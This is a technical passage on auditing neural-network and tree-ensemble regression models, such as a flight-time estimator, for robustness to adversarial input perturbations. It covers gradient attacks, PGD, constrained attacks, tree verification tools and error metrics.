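With p = 1, the attack changes a single input by the full budget. In the two bottom rows of the table, it targets one output and ignores the other, because q = ∞ counts only the largest error. Only the attack with p = q = 2 balances the outputs, and standard software finds its direction with a singular value decomposition. If the outputs have different units, the auditor has to scale them too, or the output with the largest numbers will determine the result.

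The list omits three combinations of 1, 2 and ∞: p = 2 with q = 1, and p = ∞ with q = 1 or q = 2. In all three, q is smaller than p, which makes computing the norm NP-hard for general matrices, according to a proof cited in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025). For p = ∞ and every finite rational q, Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009) prove in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* that there is some accuracy that no fast approximation method can guarantee, unless P = NP.

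The case p = ∞ shows the cause. The worst change is at a corner of the set, where every input has moved fully up or fully down, and n inputs give 2ⁿ corners. The auditor can choose each input's direction separately if the model has one output, but with several outputs the choices interact, because a direction that worsens one output may improve another. Ten continuous inputs have 1,024 corners in 512 mirrored pairs, few enough to try them all. Trying every corner is impossible for the heat-exchanger models that Roy and colleagues attacked, which have 102 inputs, so an auditor of those models should use q = ∞ or accept an approximate answer.

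### The earlier framework

Most of this derivation predates the Thales study. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018), by Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, sets up the problem with q = 2, makes the same two approximations and reaches the same kind of matrix norm. Their conference paper from earlier that year, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, already treats regression this way. The general formula for a single output also comes from the 2018 framework, where it is used mainly to attack classifiers.

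For p = ∞ and several outputs, Balda and colleagues offer a fast approximation. It orders the columns of the Jacobian from longest to shortest, increases the first input in that order, and then picks a direction for each later input so that its effect adds to the total so far. The method is not guaranteed to find the worst input change.

Gupta and colleagues cite the framework and describe its technique as similar to theirs. They add other values of q, the comparison with the true value, and the scaling matrix, which matters little for pixels but a great deal for columns in different units. They also tested on tables, whereas Balda and colleagues used only images in their regression experiments. Balda and colleagues averaged their results over 20 images, using networks that compress and rebuild a picture or add colour to a grey one.

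A second method in the 2018 framework uses the gradient of the squared error (T(x) − y)² instead of the gradient of the output, J. For a single output, this gradient equals 2(T(x) − y)J. It points the same way as J when the model overestimates and the opposite way when the model underestimates, so the method automatically picks the sign of the input change that increases the error. In the example, it would give the error of 0.7 directly. With p = ∞, this is the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers.

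However, the gradient of the squared error vanishes when T(x) = y. Balda and colleagues did not know the true colours of their grey images and had to assume that the model was right, so the gradient vanished at every image. They got around this by starting from a random point near x. An auditor usually knows y, but some rows will have a clean error close to zero, and there the sign of the error is a poor guide to which direction is worse. Computing J and trying both signs avoids the problem, and for a table this takes almost no computation. J has 49 entries for the flight-time estimator, compared with roughly 8 × 10¹¹ for a network that turns one 680 × 480 colour image into another.

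### Attacking only some of the inputs

The specification usually holds some columns fixed. Gupta and colleagues handle this with a mask, a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each input that may change and a 0 for each that may not. They replace Σ^(1/2) with DΣ^(1/2)D and solve the problem again. They warn that the shortcut of solving the original problem and then setting the forbidden changes to zero is suboptimal, and the example shows by how much.

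If the second input is frozen, the scaled gradient becomes (3, 0, 0). The new solution for p = 2 uses the entire budget on the first input, and the shift is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Zeroing the second entry of the old solution, (0.06, −0.08, 0), leaves (0.06, 0, 0) and a shift of 0.18, because most of the budget had gone to the input that can no longer move. With p = 1, this shortcut gives no shift at all. With p = ∞ and a diagonal Σ, it is harmless because each input has its own budget.

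The mask formula is reliable only when Σ is diagonal. In the earlier covariance matrix example, two inputs had a correlation of 0.98, and a budget of 0.1 let distance change by at most 0.020 standard deviations while the other input stayed fixed. The mask formula with the full covariance matrix changes distance by 0.077 standard deviations, nearly four times that limit. For p = 2, the auditor can correct this by taking the rows and columns of Σ⁻¹ for the free inputs, inverting that block, and using the result in place of Σ.

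Attacking one input at a time shows how much each contributes. In the example, the separate shifts are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the second input matters most. The same ranking can be used for faulty entries, where the specification limits how many columns may change. The auditor multiplies each derivative by the largest error allowed in that column and attacks the columns with the largest products. However, entry errors can be large, and the tangent may approximate the model poorly that far from the original input.

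### Columns that depend on other columns

The mask does not cover columns that the planning system calculates from others. In the flight-time specification, the initial estimate changes whenever distance or speed does, so holding it fixed would give the wrong gradient. By the chain rule, the correct gradient for each free column is its own derivative plus its effect through the calculated column.

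At 800 km/h, an extra kilometre adds 0.075 minutes to the initial estimate for Paris–Rome. If the model's output rises by 0.2 minutes for every minute added to the initial estimate, the total derivative for distance is 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.095 minutes per kilometre. The table shows the same calculation for the other two free columns, again with invented derivatives.

| Column | Total derivative | Limit | Largest shift |
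|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.095 min per km | 10 km | 0.95 min |
| Speed | −0.06 − 0.2 × 0.103 = −0.081 min per km/h | 10 km/h | 0.81 min |
| Departure delay | −0.05 min per min | 2 min | 0.10 min |

The specification uses p = ∞ and δ = 1, so the shifts add up to 1.86 minutes. The model predicts 108 minutes for a flight that takes 110. Raising the distance and lowering the speed and delay brings the prediction to about 109.9, and the opposite changes bring it to about 106.1. The errors are −0.1 and −3.9 minutes, both inside the limits of −8 and 4. The attack therefore finds no failure on this row, as long as the model's actual predictions match those from the tangent.

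The perturbations must also keep each column within its valid range. If an aircraft already flies at 945 km/h and the planning system rejects speeds above 950, the speed can rise by only 5 km/h but still fall by 10. With p = ∞ and one output, the auditor moves each column as far as allowed in the harmful direction. The two perturbations are then no longer equal and opposite, so the auditor has to construct each separately.

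### Why random noise understates the danger

Engineers often test a model by adding random noise to its inputs. If the model is locally linear, they can calculate how much this test misses.

Let u be a random perturbation of scaled length δ, with every direction equally likely. The output shift is g₁u₁ + … + gₙuₙ. Since u₁² + … + uₙ² = δ² and no input is special, each uᵢ² averages δ²/n. The product of two different entries averages zero, because it is positive as often as it is negative. The squared shift therefore averages

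δ²(g₁² + … + gₙ²)/n = δ²‖g‖₂²/n

Random noise of length δ shifts the output by a root-mean-square amount of δ‖g‖₂/√n. The worst perturbation of the same length shifts it by δ‖g‖₂, which is √n times as large for any gradient. In the example with three inputs, typical noise shifts the output by 0.29 and the worst perturbation shifts it by 0.5. The factor is 3.2 for the flight-time estimator's ten continuous inputs and 7 for all 49 columns. Some of the gaps that Gupta and colleagues measured on their data sets are larger than √n and others are smaller, so the formula is only a rough guide for real networks.

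Running more random tests brings the largest shift found closer to the worst shift, but slowly. With ten inputs, about one random direction in 6,000 produces a shift within 10% of the worst, counting both increases and decreases in the prediction. With 49 inputs, less than one in 10¹⁸ does.

Averaging the error over rows hides even more of the effect, because random noise moves the output towards the true value about as often as away from it. If the clean error is 2 minutes and noise shifts the output by half a minute, the error rises to 2.5 minutes on some rows and falls to 1.5 on others. The mean stays at 2 minutes, so it doesn't show the effect of the noise.

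The factor √n applies to perturbations of equal Euclidean length. If each input has its own limit, as with p = ∞, a fair comparison uses noise that moves every input up or down at random by its full limit. The factor is then ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which lies between 1 and √n and is 7/5 = 1.4 in the example. When one input dominates the gradient, the factor is close to 1, and a few random tests find nearly the worst case. The factor approaches √n only when many inputs matter about equally.

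The same square root appears in research on classifiers, where it compares distances instead of shifts. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier with d inputs withstands random noise about √d times larger than the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary between classes curves only slightly. It also shows that the factor becomes √(d/m) when an attacker controls only m randomly chosen directions.

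If an intruder controls m of a regression model's n input columns, chosen at random, the worst shift in the prediction is typically about √(m/n) of the worst shift possible with control of all n. Controlling a quarter of the columns therefore gives about half the full effect, so protecting most columns may help less than it seems.

### Where the linear approximation fails

For a ReLU network, the tangent is exact until some unit switches between zero and a positive value. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* how to calculate the distance at which this can first happen. Let z be a unit's value before the network replaces negatives with zero, and ∇z its gradient with respect to the inputs. Judged by the tangent, the nearest point at which that unit switches is |z|/‖∇z‖₂ away. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius of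 a region around the row in which the network is exactly linear. For an audit, the gradients should be taken with respect to the scaled inputs. If distance is measured with p = ∞, the sum of the absolute derivatives replaces ‖∇z‖₂.

Suppose one unit has z = 0.3 and a scaled gradient of length 2. It cannot switch within a distance of 0.15, so a budget of 0.1 is too small to switch it. Another unit has z = 0.02 and a gradient of length 1, so it can switch at 0.02. The radius is the smaller of these distances, 0.02. If the radius is at least the budget δ and the model has one output, the attack has found the worst case for that row. In a network with a thousand units, however, one of them will often be close enough to switching that the radius is below δ, and the calculation then can't show whether the attack found the worst case.

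Crossing a boundary does not always matter, because one unit among many may change the slope very little. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) tested this on a small ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits and found that it behaved linearly "to a certain degree". The test changed the images in only one direction, by making them brighter or darker as a whole, whereas an attack follows the direction in which the output changes fastest. Lee and colleagues warn that the derivatives of deep networks are unstable in general. This is a particular concern for models that fit noisy training data almost exactly.

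The attack fails worst when the gradient is zero at the original row but the output changes within the budget. For example, suppose a model has one scaled input u and outputs max(0, 10u − 0.5). At the original row, u = 0, both the output and the gradient are zero, so the attack predicts no shift and has no direction to follow. But the output starts to rise at u = 0.05 and reaches 0.5 at u = 0.1, which is still within the budget.

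Errors in the tangent approximation always make the model look safer than it is. The second step runs the real model on a permitted row, so any failure the attack finds is real, however inaccurate the tangent. If the attack finds no failure for a row, the tangent may just have pointed in the wrong direction.

As a first check, the auditor can compare the predicted shift with the actual one, T(x + e) − T(x), on every row. Large gaps mean that the model is nonlinear within the budget and that one step is not enough. Small gaps are weaker evidence that one step is enough, because the comparison tests the linear approximation only at the chosen point, and the model may be steeper in another direction. Gaps tend to grow with δ, so the method suits small sensor inaccuracies better than mistyped values or stuck sensors.

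The usual remedy is to recalculate the gradient after each of several smaller steps. Gupta and colleagues tried a refinement of this kind with q = 2 and saw only a marginal improvement. But repeated steps made Balda and colleagues' attack far more damaging on the image-colouring network.

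## Stronger attacks and models without usable gradients

Projected gradient ascent extends the one-step attack by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Researchers usually call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, and use it mostly to test image classifiers. For a regression model with one output, the attack can raise or lower the output directly instead of optimizing a classification loss.

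### Projected gradient ascent for regression

The auditor first divides each input by its scale, so that the budget δ applies directly to the changes. In the steps below, the auditor looks for overestimates when s = 1 and underestimates when s = −1.

1. Start from the perturbation that the one-step attack found.
2. Calculate the gradient g at the current row and take a step of size α. With p = ∞, add α × s × sign(gᵢ) to each input. With p = 2, add α × s × g/‖g‖₂ to the whole row.
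3. Project the row back into the allowed set. With p = ∞, cut any change larger than δ back to δ. With p = 2, shrink the whole perturbation if it is longer than δ. Then move any column that has left its valid range to the nearest valid value.
4. Repair the row by recalculating the columns that depend on others.
5. Run the model on the repaired row and keep the row if s × (T(x + e) − y) is the largest so far. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.
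6. Restart several times from random perturbations within the budget and keep the worst row from all the runs. Then repeat the search with the other sign.

Step 5 is necessary because a step can overshoot a peak, so the last row is not always the worst one. With 20 steps, 10 starts and both signs, the search needs 400 gradients per row, or 8 million for the 20,000 flights in the specification. This is practical for a small network, which can process thousands of rows at once.

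The search needs the restarts where the gradient is zero, as at u = 0 in the earlier example of max(0, 10u − 0.5), because taking more steps from there will not move it. With δ = 0.1, a random start has a one in four chance of landing on the sloping part, above u = 0.05, from which the search climbs to the maximum. Ten random starts therefore find the maximum with a probability of about 94%.

The steps also have to be long enough to cross the allowed set. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) sets the step size α to 2δ divided by the number of steps, which lets the search travel from one side of the set to the other. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019), a study of brain recordings, used 25 steps of 0.001 and tried budgets of up to 0.03. Those steps add up to about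 0.025, so the attack could not fully use the largest budgets.

Scholten's thesis also shows that one-step attacks can give misleading results. It tests TabPFN, a neural network for tables that its developers train once on synthetic data. On synthetic classification tasks with larger budgets, TabPFN withstood the one-step attack better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. This advantage disappeared when the attack used several steps and restarts.

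Gupta and colleagues got only a marginal improvement from multi-step refinement. Their refinement starts from the one-step solution, so it may have stayed near the same local maximum. They also rule it out for q = 1 and q = ∞, because those measures of output error have kinks. For a model with one output, searching for overestimates and underestimates separately avoids the kinks.

### The smallest change that exceeds the tolerance

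An auditor can also reverse the question and look for the smallest perturbation that pushes the output past a limit:

minimise ‖e‖₂ subject to T(x + e) ≥ y + t

Here t is the tolerance for overestimates. For underestimates, the condition becomes T(x + e) ≤ y − t, where t is now the tolerance for underestimates. The answer shows how much margin each row has. If δ = 1 represents the sensors' stated error limits, a row that fails at δ = 1.05 passes the audit but has almost no margin, whereas a row that fails at δ = 6 has a large one.

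Meng and colleagues adapted a well-known attack on classifiers, by Carlini and Wagner, to this problem. Their version replaces the condition with a penalty and minimises

‖e‖₂ + c × max(T(x) + t − T(x + e), 0)

The penalty is zero once the output has risen by t. A small penalty weight c may leave the output below the target, while a large c makes the perturbation longer than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c and keeps the shortest perturbation that succeeds. A change of variables keeps all inputs between 0 and 1.

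The penalty contains T(x) + t, although Meng and colleagues state the problem with y + t. The two targets differ by the clean error. Suppose a model overestimates by 0.2 at some row, its scaled gradient is (3, −4, 0), and the tolerance is 0.6. The output only has to rise by another 0.4, and the gradient has length 5, so a perturbation of size 0.4/5 = 0.08 is enough. With T(x) + t as the target, the output has to rise by 0.6, which takes a perturbation of size 0.12. At a budget of 0.1, the row fails the audit but would pass under the attack as printed, so an auditor should put y + t in the penalty.

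The published pseudocode also calculates the next value of c before checking whether the previous one worked, so the binary search matches the result to the wrong value. Swapping the two steps fixes the error.

Meng and colleagues tested the penalty method on models that predict drowsiness or reaction time from brain recordings, aiming to raise the output by 0.2. The penalty method and a multi-step gradient attack both succeeded on about 99% of rows or more, while random noise of similar or greater length never did. For a neural network that predicted drowsiness in drivers outside its training data, the average perturbation had length 0.40 with the penalty method and 1.34 with the gradient method. This comparison favours the penalty method because only that method minimises Euclidean length. The penalty method also took far more computation.

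In the same test, the average output rose from 0.237 to 0.437, but the root-mean-square error rose only from 0.212 to 0.275. Raising every prediction by 0.2 makes the overestimates worse but corrects some of the underestimates. A success rate based on T(x) + t counts those corrected rows as successful attacks.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, point out that finding a good penalty weight is often expensive. They avoid the weight by solving a series of simpler problems, each with a linear approximation of the condition, and then refining the result with second derivatives. Their method is for classifiers, but with one output, the first stage becomes a short formula. In scaled units, the next perturbation is

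e_new = g × (y + t − T(x + e) + g·e) / ‖g‖₂²

where g is the gradient at x + e. In the example, the first step from e = 0 gives (0.048, −0.064, 0), which has length 0.08. Repeating the formula corrects for changes in the slope, though it may not converge, and it breaks down where the gradient is zero. The second derivatives are no help for a ReLU network, because they are zero wherever they exist.

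A simpler option is to run projected gradient ascent at different budgets and search for the smallest one that causes a failure. Scholten searches between 0 and 4 to within 0.001, which takes 12 runs of the attack per row. The result may be larger than the true minimum, because the attack can miss smaller perturbations that also cause a failure. A plot of the share of rows that fail at each budget shows how sharply the model deteriorates as the budget grows.

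### Keeping related columns consistent

Step 4 of the search requires a rule for each relation between columns. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides a general method called CAPGD. The user writes each rule as a comparison between formulas or as a list of permitted values, and can join rules with "and" or "or". The formulas can contain columns, constants, the row's original values and the four arithmetic operations.

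CAPGD converts each rule into a penalty that is zero if the row obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For example, if the planning system rejects distances below 1,089 km for the Paris–Rome flight, the penalty is max(0, 1,089 − distance), so a distance of 1,080 km has a penalty of 9. The attack subtracts the penalties from the quantity it tries to increase, which steers the search back towards valid rows. When a rule defines one column by a formula, a repair step also overwrites that column with the formula's result.

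The flight-time rules fit this format. Calculating the direct distance between two airports requires trigonometry, but the distance is constant for each row as long as the coordinates stay fixed. The initial estimate changes by 60 × (new distance/new speed − old distance/old speed) minutes, which can be calculated with arithmetic alone.

CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random one. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have helped or when the best result has stopped improving. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's direction, which smooths the path. On credit-scoring data, CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, while an older attack with the same penalties but a fixed schedule of step sizes left it unchanged.

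Simonetto and colleagues tested only classifiers. The table lists what an auditor would have to change for regression.

| Part of the attack | CAPGD for classifiers | Regression audit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to increase | Classification loss | s × (T(x + e) − y), for each sign |
| Penalties | Added up without weights | Weighted, since minutes of error and kilometres of violation have no common unit |
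| Success | Valid row with a wrong label | Valid row with an error beyond the limit for its direction |
| Rows attacked | Correctly classified rows from one critical class | Every test row |
| Size of change | Euclidean length of at most 0.5 | Norm, Σ and δ from the specification |

CAPGD calculates the gradient as if the dependent column could change independently, then overwrites that column, which can send the search in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the dependent column is an initial estimate calculated from speed, and the output rises by 0.01 minutes per km/h when that estimate stays fixed. A higher speed also lowers the estimate, which lowers the output by about 0.021 minutes per km/h, so the output actually falls by about 0.011. When the formula is known, the auditor should use it to calculate the dependent column as part of the model's input, so that the software's gradient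 includes this effect.

A large number of rules can make the attack fail completely. On botnet data with 360 rules, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, which stayed between 95.1% and 97.8%. Simonetto and colleagues then added a slower genetic search, which varies a population of candidate rows and keeps the best. The combination, called CAA, lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD alone. A difference that large is possible only on the botnet data, so that data did allow valid rows that fool the networks, and the gradient attack had missed them.

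### Signs that an attack is too weak

Since an attack can fail while the model is still vulnerable, an audit needs evidence that its attack is strong. The simplest test is to run the attack code on a linear model, where the maximum shift is exactly δ‖g‖_r. If the attack finds a smaller shift, the code has an error.

On the real model, the worst error must not fall as δ grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Scholten found such a fall on one synthetic data set, where PGD succeeded less often at some larger budgets. The auditor should compare errors across budgets row by row, because an average can rise while the attack gets worse on some rows. Starting each search from the worst perturbation found at the previous budget prevents the fall but also hides evidence that the attack is failing, so it is better to run the check first.

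For the same reason, the worst error must not fall when the attack is allowed to change more inputs. The wine results of Gupta and colleagues fail this check. Their network predicts a red wine's quality score from 11 measurements.

| Budget | Average output shift, all 11 inputs | Average output shift, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| δ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

An attack on all 11 inputs could leave three alone and copy the attack on the other eight, so the true maximum cannot be smaller with 11. The measured result was lower with 11 most likely because the one-step attack missed the worst change on some rows. Rounding may exaggerate the difference, but it cannot reverse the order, because any number that rounds to 0.12 is smaller than any that rounds to 0.13.

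The attack's objective may also contribute, because it picks the sign that increases the error against the true score rather than the output shift. But where the model is linear, both signs shift the output by the same amount, so this explanation also requires the model to be nonlinear within the budget. The paper's relative error measure, which uses the true score, shows the same reversal, with 0.41 for all inputs and 0.44 for eight at the smaller budget.

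Another possible cause is the scaling matrix. If the experiments used a full covariance matrix, the mask formula may have let the attack on eight inputs exceed its budget. Whatever the cause, an auditor who sees this pattern should add the eight-input perturbations to the candidates for the full attack and run a multi-step search. Until then, the figure for all 11 inputs is only a lower bound on the possible shift.

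Adding steps and restarts should eventually stop improving an attack. When Scholten attacked TabPFN on breast-cancer data, raising the restarts from 5 to 10 helped more consistently than doubling the steps, a sign that the result depended on the starting point. But an attack can also level off because of its own limits. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that extra gradient steps within CAA made little difference against TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. However, on phishing-website data, raising the genetic-search iterations from 50 to 200 cut both models' remaining accuracy by more than half.

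An auditor should therefore try at least one attack of a different type. One that takes little compute is to train a simple model on the same data, attack it, and test the altered rows on the real model. On the breast-cancer data, with a budget of 0.25 standard deviations per input, direct attacks on TabPFN succeeded on 12 of 142 test rows. TabPFN misclassified about 45 of the rows that Scholten had altered to fool a linear support vector machine, at most three of which it had misclassified before the attack. For the flight-time estimator, the simple model could be a linear regression or a smaller network.

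### Why trees defeat gradient attacks

Companies often use decision trees instead of neural networks for tabular data. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) reports that industry has long relied on random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, all of which combine many trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 900 km, and ends at a leaf that holds a fixed number. A random forest averages the numbers from its trees, while gradient-boosted models such as XGBoost and CatBoost add them.

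An example model has two trees. Tree A outputs 10 if x₁ < 50 and 14 otherwise. Tree B outputs 0 if x₂ < 3 and −2 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Tree A | Tree B | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8 | 3.1 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| 50.1 | 3.1 | 14 | −2 | 12 |
| 49.8 | 2.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50.1 | 2.9 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Raising x₁ by 0.3 and lowering x₂ by 0.2 takes the output from 8 to 14. If the true value is 8 and the tolerance is 4, either change alone stays within the tolerance, but both together exceed it. The gradient is zero at the original row and after each of these changes, alone or combined, because a small enough change to either input keeps the row in the same leaves. A gradient attack therefore has no direction to follow, however many steps it takes. Estimating the slope by changing each input by 0.01 also gives zero.

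A tree model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a search from random starts amounts to random sampling. That may be enough for two inputs, but it becomes unreliable when the worst output requires many inputs to fall in narrow ranges at once. Auditors can instead use genetic searches or perturbations from another model. They can also search the leaves directly, which suits trees particularly well.

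### Searching the leaves

Every row reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the output depends only on which leaves it reaches. The worst output is therefore the highest or lowest total over all combinations of leaves that some allowed row can reach together. Finding it is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly and many are contradictory, such as one leaf that requires x₁ < 49.9 and another that requires x₁ ≥ 50.

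Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether a sum of trees can exceed zero is NP-complete, so exact search can be slow for trees as well as for ReLU networks. Their proof uses the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is satisfied and otherwise minus the total number of clauses. A single unsatisfied clause makes the sum negative, so the sum is positive only if all the clauses hold. The result also applies to regression, because the output exceeds y + t exactly when the output minus y + t exceeds zero, and subtracting a constant still leaves a sum of trees.

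Kantchelian and colleagues also give an exact method, which describes the trees as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question in the trees gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and each leaf gets a variable that equals 1 if the row ends there. Further conditions rule out contradictory values, and general-purpose software finds the smallest change that flips the classifier's label. To find the smallest change that breaks a tolerance, an auditor replaces the label condition with "output at least y + t".

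The program can also find the largest output. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the program accepts any linear objective, and the output is a linear sum of the leaf variables.

A search designed for tree ensembles can stop early and still give useful bounds on the model's output. Veritas, the tool from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time and always extends the most promising one. It ranks a partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the value of the best compatible leaf in each remaining tree.

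For example, suppose a third tree, C, gives 5 if x₁ < 49.9 and 0 otherwise, and that x₁ may change by up to 0.5 and x₂ by up to 0.3. The best leaves of the three trees add up to 14 + 0 + 5 = 19, but the 14 in A and the 5 in C require incompatible values of x₁. Choosing 14 in A forces C to 0, so the total can be at most 14. Choosing 10 in A leaves the 5 in C available, so the total can be up to 15. Veritas continues with the second choice, adds 0 from B and 5 from C, and reaches 15. No other combination can give more, so the search ends without exploring the first choice further.

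This model's lowest output is 8, which occurs only when x₁ is between 49.9 and 50 and x₂ is at least 3. Testing only the largest allowed changes would miss it, because x₁ = 49.3 gives at least 13 and x₁ = 50.3 gives at least 12. For tree models, the worst row can therefore lie well inside the allowed set.

If time runs out, Veritas, the method of Devos and colleagues, returns the worst row found so far and an upper bound on the output for any allowed row. The tested row fails if the worst row's output is beyond the tolerance, and passes if the upper bound is within it. Otherwise the tested row is undecided, and the auditor should count it separately from the passes. Veritas needs no change for regression because it already maximises a numerical output. It can also find the inputs on which two models differ most, which would help to compare an old version of a model with a new one.

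*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents an alternative called VoTE, developed at the Swedish aerospace manufacturer Saab and Linköping University. VoTE can check that a model's outputs always stay within a stated range. For the Paris–Rome flight, which takes 110 minutes, the range would be 102 to 114 minutes. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) explains that VoTE first calculates rough limits on the output for the whole set of inputs, and divides the set into smaller regions only if those limits are inconclusive. VoTE also has a robustness check, but it is unsuitable for regression because it requires the output to stay exactly the same.

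Model size limits all of these methods. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found VoTE practical for data with few inputs and models of up to 25 trees, each up to 20 questions deep. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) measured how long it took to solve Kantchelian and colleagues' program for random forests of 5 to 125 trees. The time grew exponentially or almost exponentially with both the number of trees and their depth. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore limits the time for each search.

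### Trees built to be checked

A developer who expects an audit can train a model that is easier to search. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) restrict where different trees may split the same input in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*. The thresholds must be more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so changing an input can affect at most one tree. Trees A and B meet this condition because they use different inputs, but tree C breaks it because its threshold for x₁ is only 0.1 from tree A's.

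When the condition holds and p = ∞, there are no contradictions between trees, so the auditor can quickly find the worst reachable leaf in each tree and add up the leaf values. With other values of p, the trees share a budget, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-hard. But their algorithm for those cases is fast in practice, and their checks ran up to a hundred times faster than existing tools on ordinary boosted trees.

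They tested only binary classification, where the restricted models remained accurate enough for practical use. The method should also work for regression, because each tree already outputs a number and the classifier only compares the total with a threshold. It is less certain that the models would remain accurate, because a regression model may need many closely spaced split thresholds to follow a smooth quantity such as flight time, and the restriction forbids these in different trees. The developer may have to give up more accuracy as the budget grows.

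### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL can be used on a new task without retraining. An engineer supplies the row to predict and a set of example rows with known answers, called the context. An auditor has to record the context in the specification, because replacing those rows can change the predictions as much as retraining would.

These models have gradients, but attacks that use only gradients can make the models seem more robust than they are. The table shows Djilani and colleagues' results on the phishing data, given as the share of phishing sites that each model still recognised.

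| Model | No attack | Gradient attack (CAPGD) | Gradient and genetic search (CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | not applicable | 48.3% |
| XGBoost | 97.4% | not applicable | 16.3% |

TabICL looks much more robust than TabPFN against CAPGD alone, but slightly less robust against CAA. Rows that Djilani and colleagues had altered to fool a small neural network reduced TabICL's rate further, to 17.5%, even though the attack had never used TabICL. The ranking also varies between data sets. On the credit-scoring data, the random forest kept 27.5% and the other three models kept between 9% and 10.3%.

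Other studies of TabPFN are more favourable, but they test different things. Hu and Ghelichi added up to 508 irrelevant columns to a synthetic table and saw no loss of performance. They also tested correlated columns and wrong labels, but did not search for the most damaging change to a row. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 data sets under nine conditions, including poisoned and distorted data. TabPFN's average score was higher in all nine, by 0.014 to 0.046, although one of these differences was too uncertain to be conclusive.

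None of these studies tests regression, although TabPFN can also predict numbers. The classification results justify using several types of attack on such a model, but they don't show how much an attack could change its numerical predictions.

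## Choosing error metrics and reading published results

An audit of 20,000 flights produces an estimate under attack for each flight, and whether the model looks safe can depend on how the auditor summarises those estimates. Silva and colleagues point out that no universal robustness metric exists, and the score from their tool, AURORA, works only for models that predict class labels.

### Three metrics from the 2021 study

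Gupta and colleagues measure their attack in three ways. For a model with one output, two of the metrics are simple averages over the test rows:

mean attacked error = average of |T(x + e) − y|

mean output shift = average of |T(x + e) − T(x)|

The mean attacked error measures how inaccurate the estimates become when the inputs are perturbed. The output shift measures how far the estimates move. An auditor can calculate the output shift without true values, even for flights that have not landed yet. An attack can produce a large output shift without changing the size of the error. For example, if it moves an estimate from 3 minutes above the true value to 3 minutes below it, the output shift is 6 minutes, but the absolute error is still 3 minutes.

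The remaining metric, a symmetric percentage measure that the study abbreviates to SMAPE, shows how much the error grew relative to its original size. If c is a row's clean error and a its attacked error, the row scores

2(a − c)/(a + c)

Gupta and colleagues average this score over only the rows whose error grew. A row whose error doubles scores 0.67, and the score approaches 2 as the attacked error becomes many times larger than the clean one. Despite its name, the result is not a percentage.

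A row's attacked error is at most its clean error plus its output shift. It equals that sum when the attack moves the estimate directly away from the true value, so readers can easily check from a published table whether an attack did this.

### The experiments on four data sets

Gupta and colleagues trained one type of network, with fully connected layers of ReLU units, on three public data sets and the Thales flight records.

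| Data | Quantity to predict | Rows | Inputs | Units in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Hourly electrical output | 9,568 | 4 | 10, 6 |
| Red wine | Quality score from 0 to 10 | 1,599 | 11 | 100, 100, 100, 10 |
| Abalone | Age | 4,177 | 8 (one categorical) | 256, 256, 256, 256 |
| Flights | Time en route | 3,698,627 | 14 (four categorical) | 30 in each of 10 layers |

*Multivariate Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta et al., 2022), a follow-up by the same team, gives the size of the flight network. For the public data, one fifth of the rows served as test data, or about 1,900 rows for the power plant, 840 for abalone and only 320 for wine.

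As a baseline, Gupta and colleagues added three kinds of random noise to the same test rows: Gaussian, uniform and binary. Binary noise moves every input up or down by the same amount. They rescaled each kind to the same budget as the attack. The table gives the results for p = 2 and uses the Gaussian baseline. Uniform and binary noise gave nearly the same averages.

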